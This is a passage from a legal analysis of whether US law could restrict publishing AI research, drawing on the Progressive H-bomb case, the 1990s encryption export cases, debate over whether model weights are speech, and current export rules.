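Most of that evidence came in affidavits. The Secretary of State warned that publication would help more countries obtain hydrogen bombs and irreparably harm national security, and the Secretary of Defense gave a similar warning. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, wrote that the article described essential features of the weapon that were not in the public literature. The magazine's experts replied that any diligent person could find the information. One of them, Theodore Postol, relied partly on an article Bethe had published.

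Warren held his hearing on March 26. To avoid a ruling, he proposed that five mediators, including weapons scientists and journalists, try to agree on what to delete. The magazine's lawyer answered that the editors would not compromise their right to publish. According to The Press's *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), Warren said he was disappointed, because the case "may well establish a dangerous precedent." He then issued a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until a full trial.

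### Why the judge stopped publication

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) accepted that he was imposing a prior restraint and that, as far as he knew, no American court had ever stopped a publication in this way. To justify it, he had to deal with two Supreme Court decisions in favor of newspapers.

In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges close "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers. But the Court said prior restraints might be allowed in a few exceptional cases, such as to prevent a newspaper from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. The United States was not at war in 1979, but Warren reasoned that a nuclear war could begin without warning, and he treated the technical parts of the article as equivalent to information about troop movements.

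The comparison is weak in one respect, because an enemy who learns when a troopship will sail can sink it that week, while the harm from Morland's article could take years and would depend on many other people's decisions. A government that read the article would still need, in Warren's words, "a large, sophisticated industrial capability" and a team of talented scientists. Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid some dead ends and build a bomb sooner, which is a serious harm.

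The second obstacle was *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Pentagon Papers case. Two newspapers had obtained a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam, and the Supreme Court refused by six votes to three to stop them from publishing it. Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White, would have required proof that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". (This is also the source of the standard that Mark and Scher think a scheme for classifying AI research would have to meet.)

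Warren gave three reasons for distinguishing the Pentagon Papers case. The papers described events that were at least three years old, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no statute like the Atomic Energy Act covered them. The third reason is his strongest, because several justices in 1971 had stressed that Congress had never authorized the injunction the government wanted, and in 1979 the government could point to a law that did.

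Warren's account of the danger in 1971 is less fair. White was confident that publishing the Pentagon Papers would do "substantial damage to public interests", but he still voted to allow it. The decision therefore protects the press more than Warren's summary suggests.

Warren also had difficulty showing that Morland's article was certain to cause harm. He first found that the article "could" let a country move faster or "could materially reduce" the time it needed, but later found that publication "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage". The later finding uses Stewart's language, but the evidence Warren described supports only the earlier, more cautious findings.

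He filled this gap by comparing two mistakes he could make. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously damage freedom of the press, but a later court could correct him. If he wrongly allowed it, he might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could correct. He called this a "disparity of risk". He also reasoned that people need to be alive to enjoy any other right.

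Many people make a similar argument about superintelligence, and it is hard to dismiss because an irreversible catastrophe deserves more weight than a harm that people can repair. But if the catastrophe is large enough, the argument justifies suppressing almost anything. If a paper raised the chance of human extinction by one in ten million, the expected loss among eight billion people would be 800 lives, which seems like more than enough reason to ban it. The same calculation would justify banning thousands of other papers, and nobody can measure such tiny probabilities. Stewart's test avoids this problem by requiring the damage to be practically certain.

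Warren could treat publication as having almost no benefit because he saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. Knoll and Morland disagreed because they thought printing the supposed secret was the only convincing way to show that secrecy did not work.

### Information that was already public

The magazine's main factual argument was that the article contained nothing secret. The government conceded that some of the information was public but argued that scattered facts can become dangerous when a writer puts them together, and that a court should consider the practical effect of the new publication.

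Warren largely agreed. He found that the article contained some concepts missing from the public literature, and that the rest had taken skill to select and assemble. He mentioned that the physicist G. I. Taylor had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, to show how much a clever reader can learn from public material. He also noted that only five countries had hydrogen bombs 26 years after the first American one, and suggested that more would have them if the information were easy to find.

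This last argument is weaker than Warren thought. Few countries had the factories and materials to build a hydrogen bomb, and some that could have built one chose not to. The small number of countries with the bomb is therefore poor evidence that the idea was hard to discover.

Later events helped the magazine. In May 1979 a researcher named Dimitri Rotow found detailed weapons reports on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, where government staff had put them by mistake. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, and he refused. Then Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer, wrote a senator a long letter giving his own account of how the bomb worked, and sent copies to newspapers. A small Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed the letter on September 16.

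The government abandoned the case the next day. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed it on October 1 without giving reasons (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and the magazine ran Morland's article in its November issue, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. The magazine had planned to run the article in May, so the injunction delayed it by about six months.

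The lawsuit probably spread the information more than the magazine could have alone. Until the government sued, a foreign reader could not know whether an amateur's theory was correct. The government's affidavits publicly confirmed that much of it was. They also attracted people like Hansen, who might otherwise never have tried to work out the secret.

It is less clear that publication did any harm. India claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb in 1998, and North Korea made the same claim in 2017, but no public evidence links either program to Morland's article. A government that used the article would have no reason to admit it, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

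### What the ruling is worth

People who want to restrict AI research often cite the *Progressive* case because it is the closest thing to an American court order against a scientific paper. The case is quite weak as legal authority. A federal trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, and Warren decided only that the government would probably win, based on written statements. No trial followed, and the appeals court never ruled on whether he was right.

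*The Progressive*'s *Wrestling with Leviathan* describes how the magazine's editors resisted the government's attempt to end the case without a ruling. They considered the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy provision "astonishingly broad and vague", and they had a reasonable chance of persuading the appeals court to limit it. When the government withdrew, the injunction ended but the statute stayed in force. Nearly half a century later, the Supreme Court still has not decided whether the government can forbid private people to publish what they work out for themselves about nuclear weapons.

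A judge considering a ban on AI papers could still find Warren's opinion useful. It shows that a court may accept a prior restraint if Congress has passed a specific law, respected experts warn of mass death, and the banned material is a small part of what the defendant wants to say. Some justices had already hinted at this in the Pentagon Papers case. Justice William Brennan, who opposed nearly all prior restraints, left open whether the government could suppress information that would "set in motion a nuclear holocaust".

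The case is even less helpful on criminal punishment, because the government prosecuted neither Morland nor Hansen nor their editors, although it could have tried. White had warned in 1971 that newspapers might face criminal charges for publishing material even if a court could not block its publication. The university researcher could face the same threat.

A prosecution in 1979 would have been much harder to win than the injunction. Prosecutors would have had to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt that the articles contained Restricted Data and that the defendants had reason to believe it would help a foreign nation. The defendants would have called physicists to testify that the information was public. In reply, the government would have had to explain, possibly in open court, which details were both correct and still secret. Hansen's letter was published before Morland's article,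 so prosecutors would also have had difficulty showing that the article added much to it. If the defendants had appealed a conviction, the Supreme Court might have struck down part of the Atomic Energy Act.

Some of these difficulties would be smaller in an AI case, because the researcher's paper would no longer be secret by the time of her trial and prosecutors could show that her method worked by running it. They would have far more trouble proving what she had reason to believe about a superintelligence that did not exist.

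### From a bomb design to a training method

The Atomic Energy Act shows that a country can treat a whole area of knowledge as dangerous from the moment of discovery without shutting down the rest of science. Physicists still publish freely on most subjects, partly because Restricted Data concerns a limited set of materials and machines, but the treaty's book-site draft would cover any improvement that makes frontier AI more efficient to develop. Physicists can usually tell whether they are designing a bomb, while a computer scientist with a better optimizer has no similar way of knowing whether she is helping to build a superintelligence.

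Nuclear secrecy also began before most of the important discoveries about weapons had spread. American physicists began withholding results within about two years of the discovery of fission, and the government has kept weapon designs secret ever since. AI researchers, by contrast, have published training methods for decades. A born-secret rule for AI would therefore apply mainly to improvements on methods that people around the world already use.

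If courts accepted the government's 1979 argument about combining public facts, the rule could also apply to survey articles and ordinary textbooks that contained no new methods. A writer who clearly explained how published techniques fit together might help a new laboratory more than the people who invented them.

The uses of the information differ even more. A reader can do almost nothing lawful with a hydrogen-bomb design except learn from it. A cheaper training method helps hospitals, universities and small companies, and few of its users will be trying to build a superintelligence. Warren also believed that Morland could make his political argument without the technical passages, but an AI researcher can't leave them out because they are the substance of her paper.

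Her method is more like a better way to produce nuclear material than like a bomb design. Morland's article may have explained how the weapon worked, but it did not shrink the factories needed to build one. Ord calculates that separating uranium for the first atomic bombs took about 60 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget. After the war, small teams developed centrifuges that were about 50 times as efficient as the wartime methods. Better training methods similarly shrink the cluster of chips a developer needs.

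The definition of Restricted Data provides a better argument for restricting AI research than the *Progressive* case does. It includes methods of producing nuclear material, even though power stations need enriched uranium too. Congress evidently thought the danger justified restricting useful civilian technology. But very few organizations enrich uranium, and they can work under licences and security rules. Millions of people develop or use AI, and many of them would benefit from a general reduction in training costs.

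Ord himself warns against pushing the comparison too far. He notes that the technologies people are developing now are not weapons in themselves, that the world is not on the brink of total war, and that companies and open academic projects may play a larger part than they did in the 1940s. These differences make a publication ban harder to enforce. They also make it harder to justify, although someone who expects superintelligence to cause human extinction could reply that the danger is greater than anything Szilard feared.

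A court would have to decide how much weight to give that expectation. Warren complained that "wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals" had reached opposite conclusions about Morland's article, but those experts at least agreed on what a hydrogen bomb was and what it could do. The United States had been testing them since the early 1950s. AI experts disagree about whether anyone can build a superintelligence, whether people could control it, and which research would bring it closer. A judge who stopped the researcher's paper would have to take a side on these questions before deciding whether its method mattered.

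## Encryption code and the export cases of the 1990s

Encryption research resembles AI research more closely than bomb design does, because the methods that hide a foreign army's orders also protect bank transfers and private messages. Between 1977 and 2000, the American government tried several ways to control what researchers published about encryption. Several courts concluded that computer code can be speech but disagreed about how much protection this gives someone who releases it.

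### The first attempts at control

Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes the government's codes and breaks other countries', did most of the advanced American work on codes. That began to change in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two strangers to communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the IEEE, the engineering society that had printed their paper. He warned that publishing or presenting such work might violate the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which control weapons exports. He wrote as an ordinary member of the society and did not mention his employer.

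The letter worried universities for a while. The MIT inventors of RSA, which became one of the most widely used encryption methods, delayed mailing copies of their report while lawyers studied the legal risk. At an IEEE meeting that October, Hellman presented his graduate students' work himself, because Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. The government took no action against him. The NSA said Meyer had acted on his own. In 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that requiring scientists to get licences for their own ideas about cryptography would be unconstitutional, but the regulations stayed in force.

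The government had more direct power over inventors who applied for patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, it can order an applicant to keep an invention secret, even if the applicant developed it privately. Someone who disobeys can go to prison for up to two years. In 1978 the government sent such orders to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device, and to Carl Nicolai, who had invented a voice scrambler with friends in Seattle. Davida's university protested, newspapers took up both cases, and the government withdrew both orders that year.

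The Act, one of the precedents that MIRI's treaty drafters cite, shows that Congress has been willing to punish people for disclosing their own ideas. But it covers only people who seek a patent, so the university researcher with the cheaper training method could avoid it by posting her paper without applying for one.

The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group organized by the American Council on Education recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send their manuscripts to the agency before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, and authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers took part for several years, but the NSA could not enforce the arrangement. In 1989 it objected to the publication of a paper on fast encryption by Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's who was then at Xerox. John Gilmore, a programmer who had obtained a copy,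 posted the paper online, and nobody prosecuted him.

Gregory Breit's committee had controlled fission papers much more successfully in 1940, when American physicists feared the same enemy. Many cryptographers in the 1980s did not share the NSA's fears, because they thought better encryption made people safer. A voluntary review of AI papers would also depend on how many researchers thought their own work was dangerous.

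### Snuffle

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He based it on a one-way hash function, a calculation that turns an input into a (usually shorter) output from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. The arms regulations controlled encryption software but not hash functions. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd because a programmer could easily turn a hash function into an encryption system, and Snuffle showed how.

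Bernstein described Snuffle in a paper with equations, in two short programs, and later in English instructions that translated the programs almost word for word. The programs took up less than four printed pages. They left out the hash function, so they could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence to export the paper, the programs or the English instructions. Posting encryption software online where foreigners could download it could count as exporting it. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the department did not concede until June 1995, four months after he sued, that he could publish the paper without a licence. It still required one for the programs and the instructions.

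The case went to Judge Marilyn Hall Patel in San Francisco. In April 1996 she held that source code is speech under the First Amendment. No court had held this before, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In December she ruled that the arms regulations were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they lacked adequate procedural safeguards.

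Just before that ruling, President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which issued its own licensing rules. Bernstein challenged those too, and in August 1997 Patel held that they were also an unconstitutional prior restraint. She ordered the government not to enforce them against him or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish Snuffle, but suspended the order while the government appealed.

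### Why source code counted as speech

In May 1999 a three-judge panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld Patel's decision by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher began the majority opinion by explaining that programmers write source code in a language other programmers can read. A program called a compiler then translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer can run.

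Cryptographers had testified that they use source code to describe their methods precisely and to let colleagues test them. The government offered no contrary evidence. Fletcher compared source code with a mathematician's equations and an economist's graphs. She noted that Adam Smith wrote *The Wealth of Nations* without equations, but that this would not justify making today's economists submit theirs for review.

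The government argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without conveying information to anyone. Fletcher replied that a computer cannot run source code until someone compiles it. She also rejected the idea that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could cancel a writer's constitutional protection. She said that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give the government unlimited power to license speech. Her example is no longer hypothetical, since people can now ask an AI system in ordinary English to write a program or run an experiment.

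Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He agreed that Bernstein used source code to express ideas, but thought most people wanted encryption code to keep their messages secret, and few could read it. He therefore considered exporting it closer to conduct than to speech. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own activities, but not that they were invalid for everyone. Judge Myron Bright voted with Fletcher but acknowledged that Nelson's view had some validity.

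The judges' disagreement would matter to someone who published a script for training AI models. Other researchers would read the script to check the experiments, while engineers might only run it. Fletcher's approach protects the script if researchers commonly use such code to communicate. Nelson would put more weight on what most people do with it.

### What was wrong with the licensing scheme

The panel ruled against the government because of how the licensing scheme worked, not only because it considered source code speech. It left open whether strict or intermediate scrutiny applied to the export rules.

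Officials could refuse a licence if they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy, and the rules gave them no more specific guidance. Fletcher considered this little better than no limit. Even if officials never abused such broad power, people who needed their approval might censor themselves to avoid offending them.

The scheme also lacked safeguards that the Supreme Court had required in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The Court imposed three conditions:

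- The government must decide within a short, fixed time.
- A court must be able to review the decision promptly.
- The censor must go to court to suppress the work and must prove that the law allows it.

The Commerce Department had to resolve an application within 90 days or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. An applicant who lost could appeal within the department, but officials only had to decide the appeal within "a reasonable time", and no court could review the final decision. The rules therefore failed the first two conditions, so the panel did not need to decide whether the third applied.

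Congress could design a faster scheme for AI papers, such as one that gives an agency 30 days to read a researcher's manuscript and lets her publish it unless the agency persuades a judge to stop her. This would prevent endless delay, but the agency would still need a lawful reason to stop the paper. The films in *Freedman* might have been obscene, and the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. A correct paper about cheaper training is probably protected, so the agency would have to show that it posed an extraordinary danger.

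MIRI's treaty would cause a further problem if Congress required researchers to get approval under it, because without a test for what is banned, officials would have about as much discretion as the export officials had.

But the government could avoid *Freedman* by abandoning licences and making publication a crime. The researcher could then post her paper without asking permission, but she could be prosecuted afterwards. She could still rely on Fletcher's explanation of why code is speech, but not on the ruling about licensing delays.

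The government worried that the general spread of encryption would make foreign communications harder to read. It never argued that Snuffle was dangerous enough to meet the exceptional standard in the Pentagon Papers case. In a case about superintelligence, the government would almost certainly claim an extreme danger, so a court would have to decide whether the evidence supported that claim.

### Why Bernstein never got a final ruling

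The Ninth Circuit panel's 1999 decision in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, often cited as if it settled that code is speech, was a precedent for less than five months. On September 30, the court agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. A withdrawn opinion does not bind other courts, although judges can still find its reasoning persuasive.

The rehearing never took place. In January 2000 the government relaxed its encryption rules, including those for open-source software, and in April the appeals court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer promised that officials would not enforce several parts of the rules. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein 2003) reports the lawyer as saying that officials did not want researchers at conferences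 to send "an e-mail every time they change something in an algorithm."

Relying on these assurances, Patel dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. She held that Bernstein lacked standing because he had not shown that he faced a real enough threat for a court to act. He could return to court if the government threatened to enforce the rules against him.

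He had got most of what he wanted in practice, but other researchers had no precedent to rely on. The same could happen with a ban on AI papers. If the government relaxed the ban or dropped a prosecution whenever it was about to lose, the law could discourage publication for years before any court issued a final ruling.

### A book but not a disk

About three weeks before Patel's first ruling, a judge in Washington took a much more favorable view of the export rules. Philip Karn, an engineer, wanted to export Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, a book that included source code for several encryption algorithms. The State Department decided that he did not need its approval. He then asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department classified it as a "defense article", a category that also includes tanks and body armor.

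In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the decision. Karn argued that anyone could scan the code in the book or type it into a computer. Richey replied that this took more time and effort than using the disk, as Karn had conceded, so the government could reasonably treat the book and the disk differently.

Law professor Peter Junger ran into the same distinction when he wanted to post encryption programs online to show how computers work. In 1997, the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but would need one for an electronic version if it contained the controlled software.

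| Item | Licence required? |
|---|---|
| Bernstein's paper | At first yes, then no |
| Bernstein's English instructions | Yes |
| Bernstein's source code | Yes |
| *Applied Cryptography*, printed | No |
| Disk with source code from the book | Yes |
| Junger's textbook chapter, printed | No |
| The same chapter in electronic form | Yes, if it contained controlled software |

The distinction between print and disk had some practical basis, because typing several pages of code without a mistake is tedious, but it could not stop a determined reader. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned printed books containing the source code of PGP, a popular encryption program, and rebuilt the software outside the United States. According to the Ninth Circuit, the Commerce Department had seen this weakness and reserved the right to restrict printed code that people could scan easily.

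The State Department required a licence even for Bernstein's English instructions, which no computer of the time could run. Officials evidently wanted to control more than working software.

A law that allowed AI papers but restricted training code would have the same weakness as the disk rule. A competent programmer can turn a clear description of a training method into a script, and AI coding assistants make this faster. The law would delay readers by perhaps a few days.

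### When the government regulates what code does

Richey upheld the export rules without deciding whether code is speech. He assumed that it is and then considered why the government wanted to regulate it. The government said it wanted to stop foreign targets from hiding their communications, and it did not object to any idea on the disk. Richey therefore treated the rule as content-neutral and applied the less strict *O'Brien* test.

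Karn argued that the rule achieved little because the algorithms were already available abroad and online. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to consider this argument because it regarded the danger of spreading encryption as a foreign-policy judgment for the President. A judge who took the same approach to AI might accept the government's claim that a training method brings superintelligence closer without examining the evidence. The district court's decision was not final, however, because the rules changed while Karn was appealing and the appeals court sent the case back in 1997.

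In Junger's case, a trial judge held that encryption code was too functional to qualify for First Amendment protection. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in April 2000, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it said judges should consider what the code does when deciding whether the government may regulate it.

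The Sixth Circuit also said the government must show that the harms it fears are "real, not merely conjectural", and that its rule would reduce them directly and materially. This would be a demanding standard for a law against AI papers, because nobody has built a superintelligence and a single paper may speed up progress by only a few months. But the court accepted that national security can sometimes outweigh free speech. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional, because the government had just changed them. The court never withdrew this opinion, so it is stronger authority for treating source code as speech than the *Bernstein* panel's decision.

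Of these cases, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) showed most fully how the government can restrict code that counts as speech. Film studios scrambled DVDs with a system called CSS so that only licensed players could show them. Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, helped write DeCSS, a program that removed the scrambling. Eric Corley's magazine *2600* posted the program online, and the studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. A trial judge ordered the magazine to take the program down and to stop knowingly linking to other copies in order to spread it.

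The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed that a computer program can be speech, even in object code, since some experienced programmers can read it. But it distinguished the program's expressive part, which teaches readers something, from its functional part, which makes a computer unscramble a DVD. Because the law targeted only the functional part, the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the order.

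Corley could point out that Congress had a less restrictive option, punishing people who gained unauthorized access to films. That argument might have won him the case under strict scrutiny, but intermediate scrutiny does not require the government to choose the least restrictive option. A researcher facing a similar law about AI would therefore lose one of her best arguments, that the government should regulate the people who build superintelligence instead of those who publish methods.

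The court's reasoning depended heavily on how easily people could use DeCSS. Anyone could download it, run it with a click, and pass on perfect copies. The judges contrasted this with recipes and blueprints, which have no effect unless a person understands them and decides to act. This distinction favors AI researchers, because a paper about training is much more like a recipe than like DeCSS.

People who published research still had reason to worry about the copyright law. Edward Felten, a university professor, had defeated software protecting digital music and was threatened with liability if he presented his findings publicly. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* reports that his dispute produced no definitive ruling on the law. The dispute shows how a law written mainly to control tools can also make a scientist hesitate to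 present research.

Part of the reasoning in *Karn* and *Corley* is now open to question. Both courts treated a rule as content-neutral largely because the government's purpose was unrelated to what people were saying. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a law whose wording singles out speech by content faces strict scrutiny even if its purpose is innocent. The government can still argue that a ban on releasing certain software targets the software's function, but that argument would be much harder to make for a ban on papers.

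### From a paper to a trained model

Suppose the university researcher wants to release her training method in four forms: a prose paper, a page of pseudocode (a mix of English and programming notation that people can read but computers cannot run directly), a working training script, and the weights of a model she trained with the method. The dangers and the legal protection differ considerably among these forms.

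The prose is the safest part for her to publish. It has no effect until someone reads it, so the government cannot easily claim to be regulating only a function. Bernstein's English instructions also support her. The Ninth Circuit panel considered them "nearer the heartland" of the First Amendment than his source code, although they told readers how to do almost exactly what the code did.

Pseudocode should receive nearly the same protection. Harold Abelson, a computer scientist at MIT, gave a good example in his testimony for Bernstein, where he wrote an ancient method for finding square roots in both English and Lisp, a programming language. The method starts with a guess, divides the number by the guess, averages the result with the guess, and repeats with that average as the new guess. For the square root of 2, starting with 1 gives 1.5, then about 1.4167, then about 1.4142. A reader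 can learn the method from either version.

A training algorithm is similar, though much longer. Its steps might be to choose some examples, measure the model's errors, adjust its parameters and repeat. A researcher who writes these steps in pseudocode is explaining a method, even if readers later turn it into software.

The training script raises a harder question because a computer with the necessary software can run it. Courts that followed *Junger* and *Corley* would probably protect the script as speech but allow the government to regulate what it does. The government would argue that the script is an automatic tool for building a dangerous model.

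The researcher could answer that her script has a much less immediate effect than DeCSS. Someone using it to build a frontier model must also obtain a huge amount of data and rent or buy thousands of chips. These steps require money and many human decisions, so the government would have plenty of time to stop the user.

Her answer would be weaker if the script added a dangerous ability to a model that people already had. For example, a short program might let an existing model run experiments and improve its own code without supervision, and someone could download and use it the same day. A court could accept the *Corley* reasoning for that program even if it rejected it for a large training script.

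How the author describes her software could matter too. In *Vartuli*, which the same court decided before *Corley*, the sellers of a currency-trading program told customers to follow its buy and sell signals "with no second-guessing". The court held that the program, as marketed, did not produce protected speech, because the sellers did not want customers to think about its advice. An AI researcher would have a better case if she released her script so that others could understand and check her results than if she advertised it as a push-button way to build a powerful model.

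The government could most easily defend a rule that restricted a researcher's script but left her free to publish the paper and pseudocode. Judge Richey upheld the export restriction on Karn's disk partly because Karn had not shown that it stopped him from spreading the same information in other ways. But restricting only the script would achieve little, because readers could rebuild it from the paper. To prevent that, the government would have to restrict the paper's explanation too.

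### Are model weights speech?

Model weights are the hardest form of publication to defend as speech, because anyone with suitable hardware can run them and nobody wrote the numbers in them to explain an idea.

Like Mark and Scher, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, doubts that the First Amendment protects weights. He argued in a 2024 Lawfare article, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, that the code cases protected source code because people use it to communicate with each other, and that developers seldom use weights that way.

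Courts have protected musical scores and computer code even though most people cannot read them, so the difficulty of reading a model's weights is not enough reason to deny them protection. A stronger argument against protection is that even experts cannot normally read the weights as a message from the model's developer. They have to run experiments on the model to find out what it does.

A developer might also argue that weights deserve protection because they produce language, but it is unclear whether that language is anyone's speech. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), by the law professor Peter Salib, argues that it generally is not, partly because developers do not choose what a model will say. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida was also unwilling to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's death.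 Neither directly settles whether a developer has a right to publish weights.

The case for protection would be strongest for a model that a researcher released for scientific study. Some scientists examine weights to learn how a model represents facts or carries out a task, and they need the actual numbers to check each other's findings. Bernstein persuaded the Ninth Circuit panel with testimony about how cryptographers used source code, and a researcher could offer similar testimony about weights. The government would reply, as Judge Nelson did about encryption code, that most people who download the file only want to use it.

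## Export rules for AI and the exemption for published research

The Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department rules that Daniel Bernstein challenged in the 1990s, now also cover some AI technology. They can make it a crime to send technical information abroad without a licence, but they exempt almost all public information. The university researcher can therefore post her cheaper training method publicly, although she might need a licence to email it privately to one foreign company. The exemption is part of a regulation, so officials could probably narrow it without Congress.

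### What counts as an export

"Technology" in these rules means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, or to do a few related things such as repair it. A method for training AI models fits that description. Emailing the method to another country is an export, and explaining it to a foreign student in an American laboratory can be one too. Lawyers call the second case a "deemed export."

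Not every export needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the system, decides whether the rules apply to an item and what they require, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). The requirements depend on the item, its destination and its recipient. The researcher could probably email her method to a colleague in France without a licence, because BIS's AI controls have mostly concerned chips. She would normally need a licence to send it to a company on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organizations it considers a risk.

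Someone who willfully exports without a required licence can go to prison for up to 20 years and pay a fine of up to $1 million under the U.S. Code. The Sanders bill has the same maximum prison term. "Willfully" generally means that the defendant knew she was breaking the law, so an honest mistake is not a crime, but the U.S. Code (2019) still allows civil fines of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, before any adjustment for inflation.

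### How publication removes the control

Under the published exclusion, export controls do not cover technology or software already made public. The rule is in *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Information qualifies if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it further. Putting it in an open library, presenting it at an open conference or posting it on a public website is enough, so the researcher doesn't have to ask anyone first.

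A companion rule exempts unpublished technology from the export rules if it results from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines such research as science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. The researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs* treat research intended for publication as fundamental even if no journal accepts it.

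| What she does with the method | Do the export rules apply? |
|---|---|
| Posts the paper and code on a public website | No |
| Sends a draft to a foreign journal or co-author, intending to publish | No |
| Emails it to a foreign company under a confidentiality agreement | Yes, and she may need a licence |
| Delays publication briefly to protect a patent | No |
| Decides to keep it as a trade secret | Yes, from that decision onward |

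Her intentions therefore matter a great deal. Suppose she emails the method to a laboratory in Beijing on Monday and posts it online on Friday. If she already planned to publish the method when she sent the email, the rules did not cover it. If she had promised the laboratory that nobody else would see the method, the email was an export of technology subject to the rules, and publishing on Friday would not change that.

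The same rules treat a secretive company more strictly than an open one. If a company keeps a result proprietary, as Google DeepMind has reportedly done with some of its papers, the result is subject to export control until the company publishes it.

The exemption for published research seems counterproductive if the aim is to keep a method away from a foreign rival. The usual defence is that once a method is public, a licence requirement burdens Americans without denying the method to anyone. That is a good reason not to control papers that have been online for years, but a weaker reason to let someone publish a new method, because the government could still keep it from spreading before publication.

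### The 1985 directive

The better defence of the fundamental-research rule is that open science is worth some leakage. President Ronald Reagan adopted that position in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. American officials worried at the time that the Soviet bloc was collecting university research to improve its weapons.

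The directive relied on a National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Corson's panel found that a lot of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities and open scientific communication. Reagan's policy was that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Before awarding a grant, agencies were to decide whether national security required control of the research and, if it did, to classify it.

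Applied to AI, this would limit the government fairly strictly. An agency that disliked a finished paper it had funded could not restrict it informally. It would have to classify the work, and ideally the researcher would know that before she accepted the money.

But the directive protects her less than scientists sometimes assume. It covers only federally funded research, and a president can replace it. It also allows restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which could include export law. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported academics' relief at the directive but warned that a careful reading of it and its cover memorandum revealed a loophole.

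Corson's finding also may not apply to AI. Soviet scientists could read an American physics paper and still lack the machine tools to use it, whereas a Chinese laboratory that reads a paper on training methods already has engineers, data and many of the chips it needs. The directive itself warned that leakage could become "a more significant problem" as universities, government and industry worked more closely together.

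### The AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to control AI models directly. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) tightened the rules on exporting advanced chips and created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Developers would need a licence to send these weights to any country, with an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 friendly destinations that met security conditions.

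BIS chose to control weights and chips instead of methods. It explained that weights are valuable partly because a model's basic design and supporting code are often already public, or because competitors can work them out more easily than they can train a new model, and that anyone who steals weights can copy them anywhere in the world at once. So the government designed its most ambitious AI export rule on the assumption that methods would keep circulating.

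The rule also let anyone publish weights. BIS described its general practice as requiring no licence to export open weights, because published technology is outside the regulations. A developer with a controlled model could therefore have avoided the control by publishing the weights, which would have made them available to everyone, including the governments the rule was meant to keep them from.

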